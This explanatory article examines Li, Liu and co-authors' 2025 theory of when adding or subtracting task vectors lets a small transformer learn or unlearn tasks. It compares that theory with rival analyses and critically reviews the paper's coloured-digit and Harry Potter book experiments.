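# When task vectors provably work for model editing: the analysis by Hongkang Li, Sijia Liu and co-authors

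## What is a task vector, and what did the paper set out to explain?

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually train a large network once, at great expense, on broad data. They then fine-tune it for a narrower job, such as recognising traffic signs, by training it a little longer on examples of that job. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture. Subtracting each old weight from its new value gives the task vector for that job.

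In 2022 researchers reported that they could give a model skills by adding such vectors, and remove skills by subtracting them, without further training. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which this works for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

Write Ψ(0) for the pre-trained weights and Ψᵢ for the weights after fine-tuning on task i. The task vector is then ΔΨᵢ = Ψᵢ − Ψ(0). Task arithmetic means editing the pre-trained model by adding a weighted sum of such vectors:

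Ψ = Ψ(0) + Σ λᵢ ΔΨᵢ

Ψ is the merged model, and the user chooses each coefficient λᵢ. Task addition uses a positive coefficient, and task negation uses a negative one.

Suppose a network had only two weights, with pre-trained values (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on task 1 moves them to (1.6, 1.8). Fine-tuning on task 2, again from the pre-trained values, moves them to (1.1, 2.3). The task vectors are (0.6, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). With both coefficients, λ₁ and λ₂, set to 1, the merged model has the weights (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1, 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.3) = (1.7, 2.1), which neither round of fine-tuning reached. Someone who wants task 1 without task 2 could set λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −1, which gives (1.5, 1.5). It is hard to tell whether a network with the weights (1.7, 2.1) can do both tasks, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and adding weights does not in general add abilities.

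*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses "task vector" in a different sense, for internal activations that a language model computes from the examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

### Measuring a skill and its removal

A proof that an edit works needs a measure of how well a model does a task. Li and colleagues study tasks with two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that outputs a single number f. They score each answer with the hinge loss:

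loss = max(1 − y·f, 0)

If the true label is +1, an output of 1.4 gives a loss of 0. An output of 0.3 has the right sign but a margin below 1, so the loss is 0.7. An output of −0.5 has the wrong sign and gives a loss of 1.5. The loss is 0 only when the output has the right sign and a margin of at least 1, so a network that outputs 0 for every input has a loss of 1 on each.

The generalization error of a model on a task is its expected loss on new data from that task. A generalization guarantee is a proof that this error stays below a stated bound. For a merged model that should do several tasks at once (multi-task learning), Li and colleagues require the error on each task to be on the order of a small number ε.

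*SoK* (2025), a review of machine unlearning, describes it as removing the influence of specific data from a trained model without retraining it in full. For language models, the ideal is a model whose outputs look as though it had never been trained on the data. Some methods try to delete the knowledge itself, while others only change the model's behaviour and leave internal traces. Li and colleagues' criterion for removing a task concerns behaviour. The error on the unwanted task must be at least some constant, however small ε is, while the error on the tasks to keep stays of the order of ε. A model could meet this criterion and still have a good deal of information about the unwanted task in its weights.

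### Task arithmetic in practice

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors and tried three operations on them. To test addition, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on eight classification tasks, from handwritten digits to satellite photographs. Models made by adding two of the vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. The best model made by adding all eight kept 91.2%.

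For negation, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a vector from the pre-trained weights. In the two-weight example, subtracting the second vector alone moves the weights from the pre-trained point to (0.9, 1.7), in the opposite direction to fine-tuning. On the largest of three CLIP models, negation cut average accuracy on the tasks to forget from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do badly on the target tasks, reduced accuracy on them further but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. Negation also worked on text: when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

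The third operation was analogy. If A is to B as C is to D, adding the difference between the vectors for B and A to the vector for C should help with D. For example, a classifier for sketches of lions could use the vector for sketches of dogs, plus the vector for photographs of lions, minus the vector for photographs of dogs. In their tests of analogies, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the pre-trained model, about the same gain as a hundred or so labelled examples of the target would have given.

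In these experiments, Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying different values on held-out data and keeping the best. They also noticed that vectors for different tasks were typically close to orthogonal, or at right angles, as (0.6, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3) are in the example above. They speculated that this is why the vectors interfere so little when added. The exceptions were similar tasks, such as two datasets of satellite images. The evidence therefore came mostly from largely unrelated tasks and showed little about what happens when two tasks overlap or conflict.

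People kept using model merging without an answer. Song and Zheng (2026) write in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that merging has since grown from a niche technique into a mainstream part of language-model development, with task arithmetic as one of its main methods.

### Earlier explanations

One explanation relies on linear mode connectivity, which two trained networks have if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. Song and Zheng report that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights tend to have this property, which suggests that averaging two such models is safe. It is less helpful for explaining negation, since a point like (0.9, 1.7) lies beyond the end of the line from the pre-trained to the fine-tuned weights, where the property doesn't guarantee low loss.

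Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested a more specific idea. Close to its pre-trained weights, a network's output is roughly linear in the weights:

f(x; Ψ(0) + Δ) ≈ f(x; Ψ(0)) + Δ · ∇f(x; Ψ(0))

Here x is an input, Δ is a small change in the weights, and the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If the two sides were exactly equal, that would explain task arithmetic, because adding two task vectors would add their changes in output and subtracting one would subtract its change. Training such a linearized network amounts to fitting a kernel method, in which the prediction for a new input depends on how closely that input's gradient aligns with the gradients of the training inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this alignment. The approximation becomes exact for networks of infinite width.

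Real CLIP models did not fit this explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the sum of the ordinary task vectors for eight tasks to the linear approximation of one CLIP model. Average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% when they applied the vectors to the network itself. Task arithmetic must therefore depend partly on the nonlinear behaviour that the approximation leaves out.

They proposed weight disentanglement as the property that matters. A model has it if each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. Pre-training seems to produce this property, since adding task vectors gave accuracy no better than chance in networks that started from random weights. Linearization was also useful as a method, despite its failings as an explanation. When they fine-tuned the linearized model from the start, instead of linearizing afterwards, accuracy on the eight tasks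 rose to 76.5%.

However, a perfectly disentangled model can still do a task badly, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues similarly object that the NTK analysis gives no generalization guarantee, and that it cannot explain task vectors in nonlinear models unless one accepts the kernel assumptions. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had already found something close to this second point by experiment.

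### The paper and its questions

Hongkang Li, the first author, and Meng Wang, the corresponding author, were both at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Their co-authors were Yihua Zhang of Michigan State University, Shuai Zhang of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, and Sijia Liu of both Michigan State and IBM Research. Liu had also co-written *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), a review that links unlearning to model editing and identifies the exact scope of what a model should forget as a neglected problem in the field. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the task-vector paper for 2025 and chose it for an oral presentation, which Li (2025) places in the top 1.8%.

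Four of the six, Li, Wang, Liu and Chen, had already analysed a single task in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (2023). They studied a network with one self-attention layer, which lets each part of the input draw on the other parts, followed by a two-layer perceptron. Each input is a set of tokens, such as patches of an image. The label depends on which of two kinds of token is more numerous, and all the other tokens are background. They proved that training by stochastic gradient descent can bring the generalization error to zero given enough examples, and that attention concentrates on the tokens that determine the label.

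The 2025 paper keeps the shallow network, the majority vote and the hinge loss. It drops the earlier assumption that training starts from a reasonably good model and uses random initial weights instead. It also has to describe in finer detail how fine-tuning changes the weights, because it studies the sum of two such changes.

To see how the relation between tasks matters, Li and colleagues needed pairs of tasks whose relation they could set by hand. They used Colored-MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, had built from a standard collection of grey handwritten digits by colouring each one red or green. Colour there was a deliberate trap, since it predicted the label in training without having any real connection to it. Li and colleagues ask the network whether a digit is odd or even. In the first dataset of every pair, 95% of the odd digits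 are red and 95% of the even digits are green, so a network could get 95% of the answers right from colour alone. Only the second dataset varies:

| Relation to the first task | Odd digits that are red | Even digits that are red | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 10% | 0.891 |
| Irrelevant | 50% | 50% | 0.164 |
| Contradictory | 5% | 95% | −0.849 |

In the aligned pair, the rule "red means odd" works for both tasks. In the irrelevant pair it is useless for the second task, and in the contradictory pair it is wrong 95% of the time. For the last column, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each dataset, centred the two models' outputs for the test images and averaged the cosine similarity between them. In the theory, task correlation (α) is simply the inner product of two directions that represent the tasks. It ranges from −1 to 1, and tasks are aligned when it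 is positive, irrelevant when it is zero and contradictory when it is negative.

The correct answer for each digit is the same in all of these datasets, so a network that used only shape could do every task in the table. "Contradictory" refers to the colour shortcut, which training strongly encourages a network to learn. The formal definition of weight disentanglement doesn't cover these datasets, because it assumes that different tasks have no inputs in common, and each dataset contains red and green digits of both parities, in different proportions.

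Li and colleagues ask two questions. The first is how the correlation between tasks quantitatively determines which coefficients work for learning two tasks together and which work for unlearning one. Their theorems on addition and negation address this. The second is why a mixture of task vectors can handle an out-of-domain task, one for which nobody has made a vector, and how to choose the coefficients for it. The analogies of Ilharco and colleagues were a special case in which the relation between the tasks determined in advance how to combine the vectors. Here the new task may resemble one known task and conflict with another, and there is no analogy from which to work out how much of each vector to use.

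## Why can adding two task vectors give a model that does both tasks?

To answer this, Li and colleagues use data simple enough for them to follow a network's weights all the way through training.

### The data and the network

Each input is a list of tokens, and each token is a vector of length 1. A task has one discriminative pattern, a vector μ. Every token is μ, its opposite −μ, or one of M neutral vectors, which are at right angles to μ and to one another. The label is +1 if the input has more μ tokens than −μ tokens, and −1 if it has more −μ tokens.

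An input of ten tokens might contain four μ, one −μ and five neutral tokens. Its label is +1 because μ outnumbers −μ. The four μ tokens are label-relevant, and the −μ token is a source of confusion. For a network that relies on colour in the coloured digits, a red patch would be something like μ and a green one something like −μ.

Each task has its own pattern, μ₁ for the first and μ₂ for the second, and the task correlation α is their inner product. The patterns are 60 degrees apart if α = 0.5, at right angles if α = 0, and 120 degrees apart if α = −0.5. The neutral vectors are at right angles to both patterns.

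The network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head:

zₗ = Σₛ pₗₛ xₛ, where pₗₛ is proportional to exp(xₛ · W xₗ)

f(X) = the average over all tokens l of Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(Vᵢ · zₗ)

For each token xₗ, the network computes zₗ, a weighted average of all the tokens in the input. The attention matrix W determines the weights pₗₛ, which add up to 1. Each of m neurons then takes the inner product of zₗ with its own row Vᵢ of the matrix V, and ReLU replaces a negative result with 0. Neuron i has a fixed output weight aᵢ, either +1/√m or −1/√m, whose sign determines whether the neuron can raise or lower the output.

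Training changes only W and V, using stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss. Both matrices start with small random entries, so the theory's "pre-trained" model has learned nothing useful, and a task vector is almost equal to the fine-tuned weights.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Before training, W is close to zero, so every token in the example gets a tenth of the attention. The average zₗ then contains 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 of μ, plus a mixture of neutral vectors.

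Li and colleagues prove that training raises the attention score μ · Wμ to the order of log T after T steps. Suppose it reaches 3. When the network processes a μ token, each μ in the input has a weight proportional to e³, or about 20. Each neutral token has a weight proportional to 1, and the −μ token has a weight proportional to e⁻³, or about 0.05. The four μ tokens together get about 94% of the attention. The score (−μ) · W(−μ) is also 3, so when the network processes the −μ token, that token gets about 79% of the attention.

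Training changes V as well. A constant fraction of its rows grow large, while the rest stay small. The large rows turn towards μ if their neurons raise the output and towards −μ if their neurons lower it. In the example, four tokens strongly activate the neurons that raise the output and only one activates those that lower it, so the output is correctly positive.

By Lemma 1 of the paper, a model has a generalization error of order ε on a task if its weights have both of these properties for that task's pattern. By the same lemma, fine-tuning produces both properties if the batch size is at least of order ε⁻² log M and the number of steps is of order 1/(ηδ²), where η is the step size and δ is the average share of label-relevant tokens in an input. Halving δ makes training take about four times as long.

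The first half of the lemma is the useful one for task arithmetic, because a merged model has no training process to analyse. Li and colleagues only have to check whether the merged model's weights have the two properties for both patterns.

### Why the two parts respond differently to correlation

After fine-tuning on task 1, the attention matrix is roughly a multiple of μ₁μ₁ᵀ. An attention score compares two tokens, so the pattern enters it twice. For a pattern μ₂ with correlation α to μ₁,

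μ₂ · W₁μ₂ ≈ α² × (μ₁ · W₁μ₁)

The model takes the inner product of a row of V with only one averaged token at a time. If the row points along μ₁, its inner product with μ₂ is α times its inner product with μ₁.

At α = −0.5, the attention part of the first task vector works on task 2 with strength α² = 0.25, and the V part works with strength α = −0.5. Because squaring removes the sign, a vector from a contradictory task still helps the network find the tokens that matter, but the negative V part pushes the output towards the wrong label.

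Now consider the merged model Ψ(0) + ΔΨ₁ + λΔΨ₂. Fine-tuning brings each model's margin on its own task to about 1, since the hinge loss gives no reason to go further. If the attention stays concentrated, the merged model's margins are approximately

task 1: 1 + λα

task 2: λ + α

Each task gets the full contribution of its own vector, multiplied by that vector's coefficient, plus α times the other vector's contribution. ReLU makes the network nonlinear, but in this setting its effects cancel out, to a first approximation, when summed over neurons.

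### The condition for successful addition

A low hinge loss requires a margin of at least 1. This requires λα ≥ 0 on task 1 and λ ≥ 1 − α on task 2. Theorem 1 adds an allowance for error, β. If α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β, the generalization error is at most of order ε + |λ|β on task 1 and at most of order ε on task 2.

The allowance β covers two imperfections of training. Some attention always goes to the wrong tokens, and because each batch is a finite sample, the rows of V pick up small components in neutral directions. The second effect adds a term of order ε√M, so the more neutral vectors there are, the more accurate fine-tuning must be to keep β small. In slides from April 2025, Li and colleagues give β as being of order 1/d, where d is the token dimension.

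Adding more of the second vector also adds more of its errors, which is why λ multiplies β on task 1. The theorem sets no upper limit on λ, but its guarantee weakens as λ grows. With β = 0.05 and λ = 20, the bound on task 1 error is about 1, no better than the error of a network that outputs 0 for everything. The bound is pessimistic for aligned tasks because it leaves out a gain of order λα in the task 1 margin that appears in the proof.

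The next table uses the approximate margins, with β = 0.05 as an illustration, since the theorem does not fix the constants.

| α | λ | Margin on task 1 (1 + λα) | Margin on task 2 (λ + α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.275 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.55 | 0.225 | 1.05 |

The first two rows use the smallest λ that the theorem allows. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first one already does part of the work. With irrelevant tasks neither vector helps or harms the other, and λ has to be slightly above 1. (The paper's remark on the theorem prints 1 − β for this case, but the theorem and its proof give 1 + β.)

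The irrelevant case is an example of weight disentanglement, in which each vector affects only its own task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* identifies a more general cause, proving that disentanglement follows if a model uses distinct internal features for different tasks. Here those features are the two perpendicular patterns.

For α = −0.5, no λ meets both conditions, because task 1 requires λ to be zero or negative and task 2 requires it to be at least 1.55. Li and colleagues conclude that a merged model can hardly do well on two contradictory tasks.

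That conclusion depends on the margin of 1 and on the fixed coefficient of the first vector. At λ = 1 both margins are 0.5, which is too small for a low hinge loss but still gives the right label. Doubling both coefficients, to 2ΔΨ₁ + 2ΔΨ₂, would raise both margins to 1. By the same arithmetic, a coefficient of 1/(1 + α) on each vector would give margins of 1 for any α above −1. For strongly contradictory tasks, though, the coefficients and the errors that come with them would become very large. Theorem 1 does not cover rescaling both vectors, so it does not show that contradictory tasks can never be added.

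### The test on coloured digits

Li and colleagues tested the theory with ViT-Small/16, a many-layered image transformer already trained on a large general image collection. They fine-tuned it on each coloured-digit dataset and tried every λ from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The table shows the λ that gave the highest total accuracy for each pair, with the change from the separately fine-tuned model in brackets.

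| Relation | Measured correlation | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0.2 | 95.62% (0.00) | 92.46% (−3.23) |
| Irrelevant | 0.164 | 1.4 | 91.83% (−3.06) | 88.40% (−5.65) |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | 0.6 | 79.54% (−16.70) | 62.52% (−33.72) |

The results follow the order the theory predicts. The aligned pair did best with a small fraction of the second vector (λ = 0.2), and the irrelevant pair with more than the whole vector (λ = 1.4). The contradictory pair did badly even at its best λ, given that guessing would score about 50%. If the measured correlations stand in for α, the thresholds 1 − α are 0.109 for the aligned pair and 0.836 for the irrelevant pair, before adding β, and the best values of λ are above them. For the contradictory pair, both approximate margins would be positive at λ = 1, but they would be only 0.15, which small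 errors could easily eliminate.

The evidence is still limited because it comes from three pairs of tasks built from one set of digits, and Li and colleagues chose λ using the same test accuracies they report.

The measured correlation is the cosine similarity between the two models' centred outputs, averaged over test images. It is also a rough substitute for α, and a user could compute it before merging with only the two models and some test inputs.

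However, this estimate measures how consistently two models agree, not the angle between two patterns. If a model has a single output, as in the theory, each cosine can only be +1 or −1. In the paper's data model, the estimate would then be close to 1 for any clearly positive α, because a model from task 2 gives outputs with the right sign on task 1 whether its margin there is 0.2 or 0.9. The measured value is good evidence of whether two tasks are aligned or contradictory, but weak evidence for the exact threshold 1 − α.

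### Is the setting too simple?

Li and colleagues analyze one-layer networks that started from random weights, which people do not merge in practice. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, point out that these guarantees depend on one architecture and one model of the data, and offer a theory that assumes neither. They also give little attention to contradictory tasks, which they consider rare outside deliberately adversarial examples.

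Li and colleagues accept that the setting is simplified and leave more complex models to future work. They reply that they prove properties of task vectors that rival analyses assume. Zeng and colleagues assume that fine-tuning has converged and that the task vectors are short and nearly orthogonal. Li and colleagues derive the form of the vectors from the training algorithm, for aligned and contradictory tasks as well as irrelevant ones. They also point to their experiments on larger networks.

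They also partly address the restriction to two labels. A task with 2ᶜ classes can be split into c yes-or-no questions, each with its own pattern and its own copy of the network. The number of training steps and examples then grows by a factor of about c², so sixteen classes would take about 16 times as much training as two. This extends the theorem to more classes by placing small networks side by side, but real classifiers share most of their weights between classes.

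The assumption of random starting weights is harder to defend. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic failed in real networks that started from random weights, whereas Li and colleagues prove that it works in their model, which also starts from random weights. The likely reason is that each task's pattern in their data model is already a fixed direction in the input, while a deep network first has to learn such features through pre-training. If so, the theory describes what happens once good features exist but doesn't explain how pre-training produces them.

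### Two theories for other architectures

The argument of Zeng and colleagues is short. At the fine-tuned weights for a task the gradient is zero, so for small moves away from them the loss rises at most in proportion to the squared distance. Let L measure how sharply the loss curves there, let C be the largest squared length of any task vector, and let s be the largest cosine similarity between two vectors, ignoring its sign. Zeng and colleagues require the coefficients to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The squared distance from the merged model to any of the fine-tuned models is then at most 2C(1 + s), and it follows that

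rise in loss on each task ≤ L · C · (1 + s)

The bound holds for any architecture and does not grow with the number of tasks. But s is never more than 1, so the relation between tasks can change the bound by at most a factor of two. Because s does not depend on the sign, the bound is also the same for aligned and contradictory vectors. The size of the bound depends mostly on C, and the result is useful only if the vectors are short. Zeng and colleagues note that C can grow in proportion to the number of weights.

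A more serious limit is that the theorem shows that merging does limited damage compared with fine-tuning, but not that adding a vector gives the model a skill it lacked. The unedited pre-trained model is also close to every fine-tuned model, at a squared distance of at most C, so the same argument gives it a bound of L · C/2, which is lower than the bound for the merged model. Theorem 1 does show that adding a vector can give the model a new skill, for its small network. The requirement that the coefficients add up to 1 also excludes the merged models in Theorem 1 whenever λ is positive.

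Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, compare task arithmetic with joint training, in which one model learns all the tasks at once. They assume full-batch gradient descent, where each step uses the whole dataset, so one epoch (a pass through the data) is a single step. After one epoch, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient of the task's loss times the step size η. Adding the vectors for several tasks, all with coefficient λ, is therefore the same as taking one step of joint training with step size λη.

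After more than one epoch, the two procedures give different results because each separately trained model computes its later gradients at its own weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap is of order η². It depends on the curvature of the losses and on how much the tasks' gradients differ. They explicitly bound the leading term only for feed-forward networks with bounded weights and inputs, not transformers, and that bound grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs. The analysis does not strictly apply to Adam, a widely used optimizer.

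Their experiments on seven image datasets suggest that the first epoch matters most. Gradients from the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those from the first, and merging models after one epoch gave results competitive with merging fully trained ones. Crisostomi, one of the co-authors, later used the gradient view in the thesis *Model Merging* (2026) to explain both the success and the limits of task arithmetic.

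This account covers far more networks than Li and colleagues' theorem, but it gives no generalization guarantee. It shows that adding task vectors imitates joint training, but does not establish how well a jointly trained model would do. The two analyses also differ on how long to fine-tune. Theorem 1 relies on fine-tuning each model until its error is small, because β shrinks with ε, while Zhou and colleagues' analysis favours stopping early, before the separately trained models drift away from the joint path. These results are compatible because the patterns in Li and colleagues' data model stay fixed and long training only sharpens the vectors, whereas in a deep network it can also change the features that the tasks share.

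## When does subtracting a task vector make a model unlearn a task?

Theorem 2 is about the same merged model as Theorem 1, Ψ(0) + ΔΨ₁ + λΔΨ₂, but now the model should do task 1 and fail at task 2. Li and colleagues prove that the error on task 1 is at most of order ε + |λ|β, and the error on task 2 at least some constant, in three cases:

| Relation between the tasks | Correlation | Values of λ in Theorem 2 |
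|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | α = 0 | λ ≤ 0 |
| Contradictory | α < 0 | from about −1/α² to just below 0 |
| Weakly aligned | 0 < α < 1 − c | 0 ≤ λ ≤ c/2 |

Here c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The approximate margins, 1 + λα on task 1 and λ + α on task 2, explain most of the table.

### The three cases

If the tasks are irrelevant to each other, the margin on task 1 is 1 for any λ. At λ = 0 the network outputs roughly 0 on task 2, and a negative λ does not provide the margin it lacks there. The only drawback of subtracting more is a larger error term, |λ|β.

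If the tasks are contradictory, subtraction helps task 1. With α = −0.5 and λ = −1, its margin rises from 1 to 1.5. The lower limit on λ comes from the attention matrix. Since the second vector's effect on attention depends on α², subtracting it weakens the attention that task 1 needs, even when the tasks conflict:

μ₁ · (W₁ + λW₂)μ₁ ≈ (1 + λα²) × (μ₁ · W₁μ₁)

With α = −0.5, the factor 1 + λα² is 0.75 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = −2 and 0 at λ = −1/α² = −4. In the ten-token example, the four μ tokens got 94% of the attention after fine-tuning. Their share falls to about 88% at λ = −1, about 77% at λ = −2 and 40% at λ = −4, the same as before training. If λ is below −4, the network attends to the wrong tokens. The theorem gives this limit on λ only up to a constant factor. For weakly contradictory tasks, the error term becomes a problem before λ reaches the attention limit. At α = −0.1 that limit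 is about −100, but with β = 0.05 the bound on the task 1 error is already useless at λ = −20.

The paper states the upper limit on λ for contradictory tasks in three inconsistent ways. The theorem and its proof both use a very small negative number, and the table follows them. Based on the approximate margins, λ = 0 should also work, because the model fine-tuned on task 1 alone has a margin of 1 on task 1 and a negative margin, α, on task 2.

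For aligned tasks, the theorem's range for λ excludes subtraction. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.4, λ can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The margin on task 2 is then at most 0.7 and the hinge loss at least 0.3, which counts as a constant error. Subtracting the vector would lower the margin on task 2 further, but at λ = −1 it would also cut the margin on task 1 from 1 to 0.5 and weaken the attention by a quarter, because the two patterns share a component and negation removes it from both tasks. The proof shows that the error on task 1 then grows at least in proportion to |λ|α until it reaches a constant. If α is close to 1, even leaving the second vector out does not make the model unlearn task 2, because the first vector is enough to do both tasks.

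### What the theorem counts as unlearning

Networks with a constant error on task 2 can behave very differently. In the aligned example, the loss is at least 0.3, but the output has the right sign, so the network still labels the inputs correctly. Networks that output 0 or give the wrong label also meet the criterion, though only a network that outputs 0 behaves as if it had never learned the task.

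In the theorem, the model being edited never learned task 2. With λ = 0, the merged model is the model fine-tuned on task 1, and for irrelevant tasks this already counts as successful unlearning. For those tasks, the theorem shows that subtracting ΔΨ₂ does little harm to performance on task 1, but the model had no skill in task 2 to remove.

A developer who wants to remove a skill starts with a model that has it. Li and colleagues do not treat that case, but the simplest version of it follows from their theorem. Suppose the model is Ψ(0) + ΔΨ₁ + ΔΨ₂ and the developer subtracts κΔΨ₂. The coefficient that remains is λ = 1 − κ, so the conditions on λ become conditions on κ:

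- For irrelevant tasks, κ must be at least 1, so the developer has to take out the whole vector.
- For contradictory tasks, κ can range from just above 1 to about 1 + 1/α². The vectors interfere from the start, however, so the model would have done neither task well.
- For weakly aligned tasks, κ must lie between 1 − c/2 and 1. Subtraction is now the right operation, but it can only undo the addition. With α = 0.5, the margin on task 2 falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 at κ = 1. The remaining 0.5 comes from the task 1 vector, and subtracting more would push the margin on task 1 below 1.

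Even this version assumes that the developer has the exact vector that was added to the model. In practice, a model often learns all its tasks in one training run, and a vector made afterwards for one task only approximates what the model learned about it during that run.

### The test on coloured digits

Li and colleagues tested unlearning on the same three pairs of coloured-digit datasets they used for addition. This time they chose the λ that gave the largest gap between accuracy on task 1 and accuracy on task 2. The last column of the table is calculated from the colour proportions, for a classifier that labels every red digit odd and every green digit even.

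| Relation | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Colour alone (task 1, task 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% | 95%, 50% |
| Aligned | 0.0 | 95.20% | 90.51% | 95%, 90% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% | 95%, 5% |

The best coefficients fit Theorem 2. Subtraction worked for the irrelevant and contradictory pairs. For the aligned pair, the best choice was to leave out the second vector, and the model could still do task 2. For the contradictory pair, the best coefficient was −1, the lowest value tested, so a lower value might have done better.

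On a question with two possible answers, a model with no information would guess and get about 50% accuracy. The edited model's accuracy is 4.97%, so reversing its outputs would give a classifier with 95.03% accuracy. The edit therefore inverted the model's answers but left the information needed to answer correctly.

All six accuracies in the last column are within one percentage point of what colour alone would give, so the edited models seem to rely on colour and make little use of the digits' shapes. For the irrelevant pair, a plausible reason is that colour is useless in the second dataset, so that dataset's task vector has to contain the skill of reading shapes, and subtracting it removes that skill. If so, the edit removed the correct rule and kept the shortcut. It is unclear how much of the reliance on colour was due to subtraction, because Li and colleagues do not tabulate the accuracies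 at λ = 0 for the irrelevant and contradictory pairs, and a model fine-tuned only on task 1 may already depend mostly on colour.

### The test on books

The experiments with language models are closer to practical unlearning because they start from a model that has learned the material to be forgotten. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on three books together: the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*. To get a task vector for the first Harry Potter novel, they fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on that novel alone. They then added this vector to the jointly trained model with coefficients from 0 to −1.

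They scored the models' text with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the text shares with the book. They estimated from model outputs that the first Harry Potter novel has a correlation of 0.498 with the second and 0.239 with *Pride and Prejudice*. They repeated the test with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights (here 0.35% of the parameters), and then used LoRA on a larger model, Phi-3-small. The table gives the fall in Rouge-L at λ = −1.

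| Model | Harry Potter 1 (target) | Harry Potter 2 | Pride and Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, full fine-tuning | 37.23% | 34.71% | 15.13% |
| Phi-1.5, LoRA | 35.53% | 24.11% | 13.83% |
| Phi-3-small (7 billion parameters), LoRA | 55.61% | 41.9% (printed as 52.29%) | 20.65% |

The paper reports a 52.29% fall for Harry Potter 2 on Phi-3-small, but its scores of 0.2688 before the edit and 0.1563 after give a fall of 41.9%. Either the percentage or one of the scores is wrong. With either figure, the fall for Harry Potter 2 was at least about twice as large as the fall for *Pride and Prejudice*.

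In all three runs, performance fell more on the book more closely correlated with the target, as the theory predicts. This agrees with the bound in the proof of Theorem 2, where the damage to an aligned task grows with |λ|α. Li and colleagues take it as verification of the theorem itself, but the theorem guarantees nothing for negation of aligned tasks. The sizes of the drops fit the theory less well, since with full fine-tuning performance fell almost as much on Harry Potter 2 as on the target, although their measured correlation was only about 0.5.

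This spillover would be welcome to someone who wants a model to forget all of J.K. Rowling's writing, but not to someone who wants to remove only the first novel. In the second case, the edit would fail the paper's criterion, which requires a low error on every task the model should keep.

The experiment lacks several controls. Li and colleagues do not report how the original Phi-1.5 scored on the three books before fine-tuning, so there is no baseline for a model that was never trained on them. They also did not subtract a random vector of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues had done, or test the edited model on unrelated tasks. Part of the fall on all three books could therefore be general damage to the model's writing. Rouge-L can't distinguish such damage from unlearning, because gibberish also scores low. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls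 this kind of output evaluation inadequate and adds measures of word variety, sentence meaning and factual correctness. Both correlations in the experiment are also positive, so it does not test any case in which Theorem 2 recommends subtraction.

### A stricter standard

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a review that Liu co-wrote, sets a higher standard for unlearning than a large error on the target. Researchers should define exactly what the model should forget, specify how it should respond instead, and test whether adversaries can recover what was removed. The book experiments do not make clear whether the model was meant to forget the second Harry Potter novel, and they include no attempt to recover the text. The theorem does not specify a response either, since any output with a large enough loss satisfies it. On the contradictory digits, an adversary would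 only have to reverse the model's answers to recover the task.

Many researchers compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the data to forget, but the retrained model can still have low error on that data. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) report a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the data to forget were a random tenth of the training images. The retrained model still labelled 94.76% of those images correctly, because it had learned to recognise similar ones. Li and colleagues' criterion requires high error, so it would count this ideal result as a failure to unlearn. Their theorem, however, concerns removing a whole concept, not the influence of particular examples. Such questions remain unsettled, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists definition and evaluation among the field's fundamental challenges.

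### Later methods of negation

With plain negation, the accuracy that remains on the task to forget can vary by up to 15 percentage points depending on the fine-tuning settings. To reduce this variation, Kim and colleagues fine-tune 10 to 30 models on the same data with different settings. They keep only the task vector entries that have the same sign in every model, set the others to zero, and subtract the average, which changes only 5–10% of the weights.

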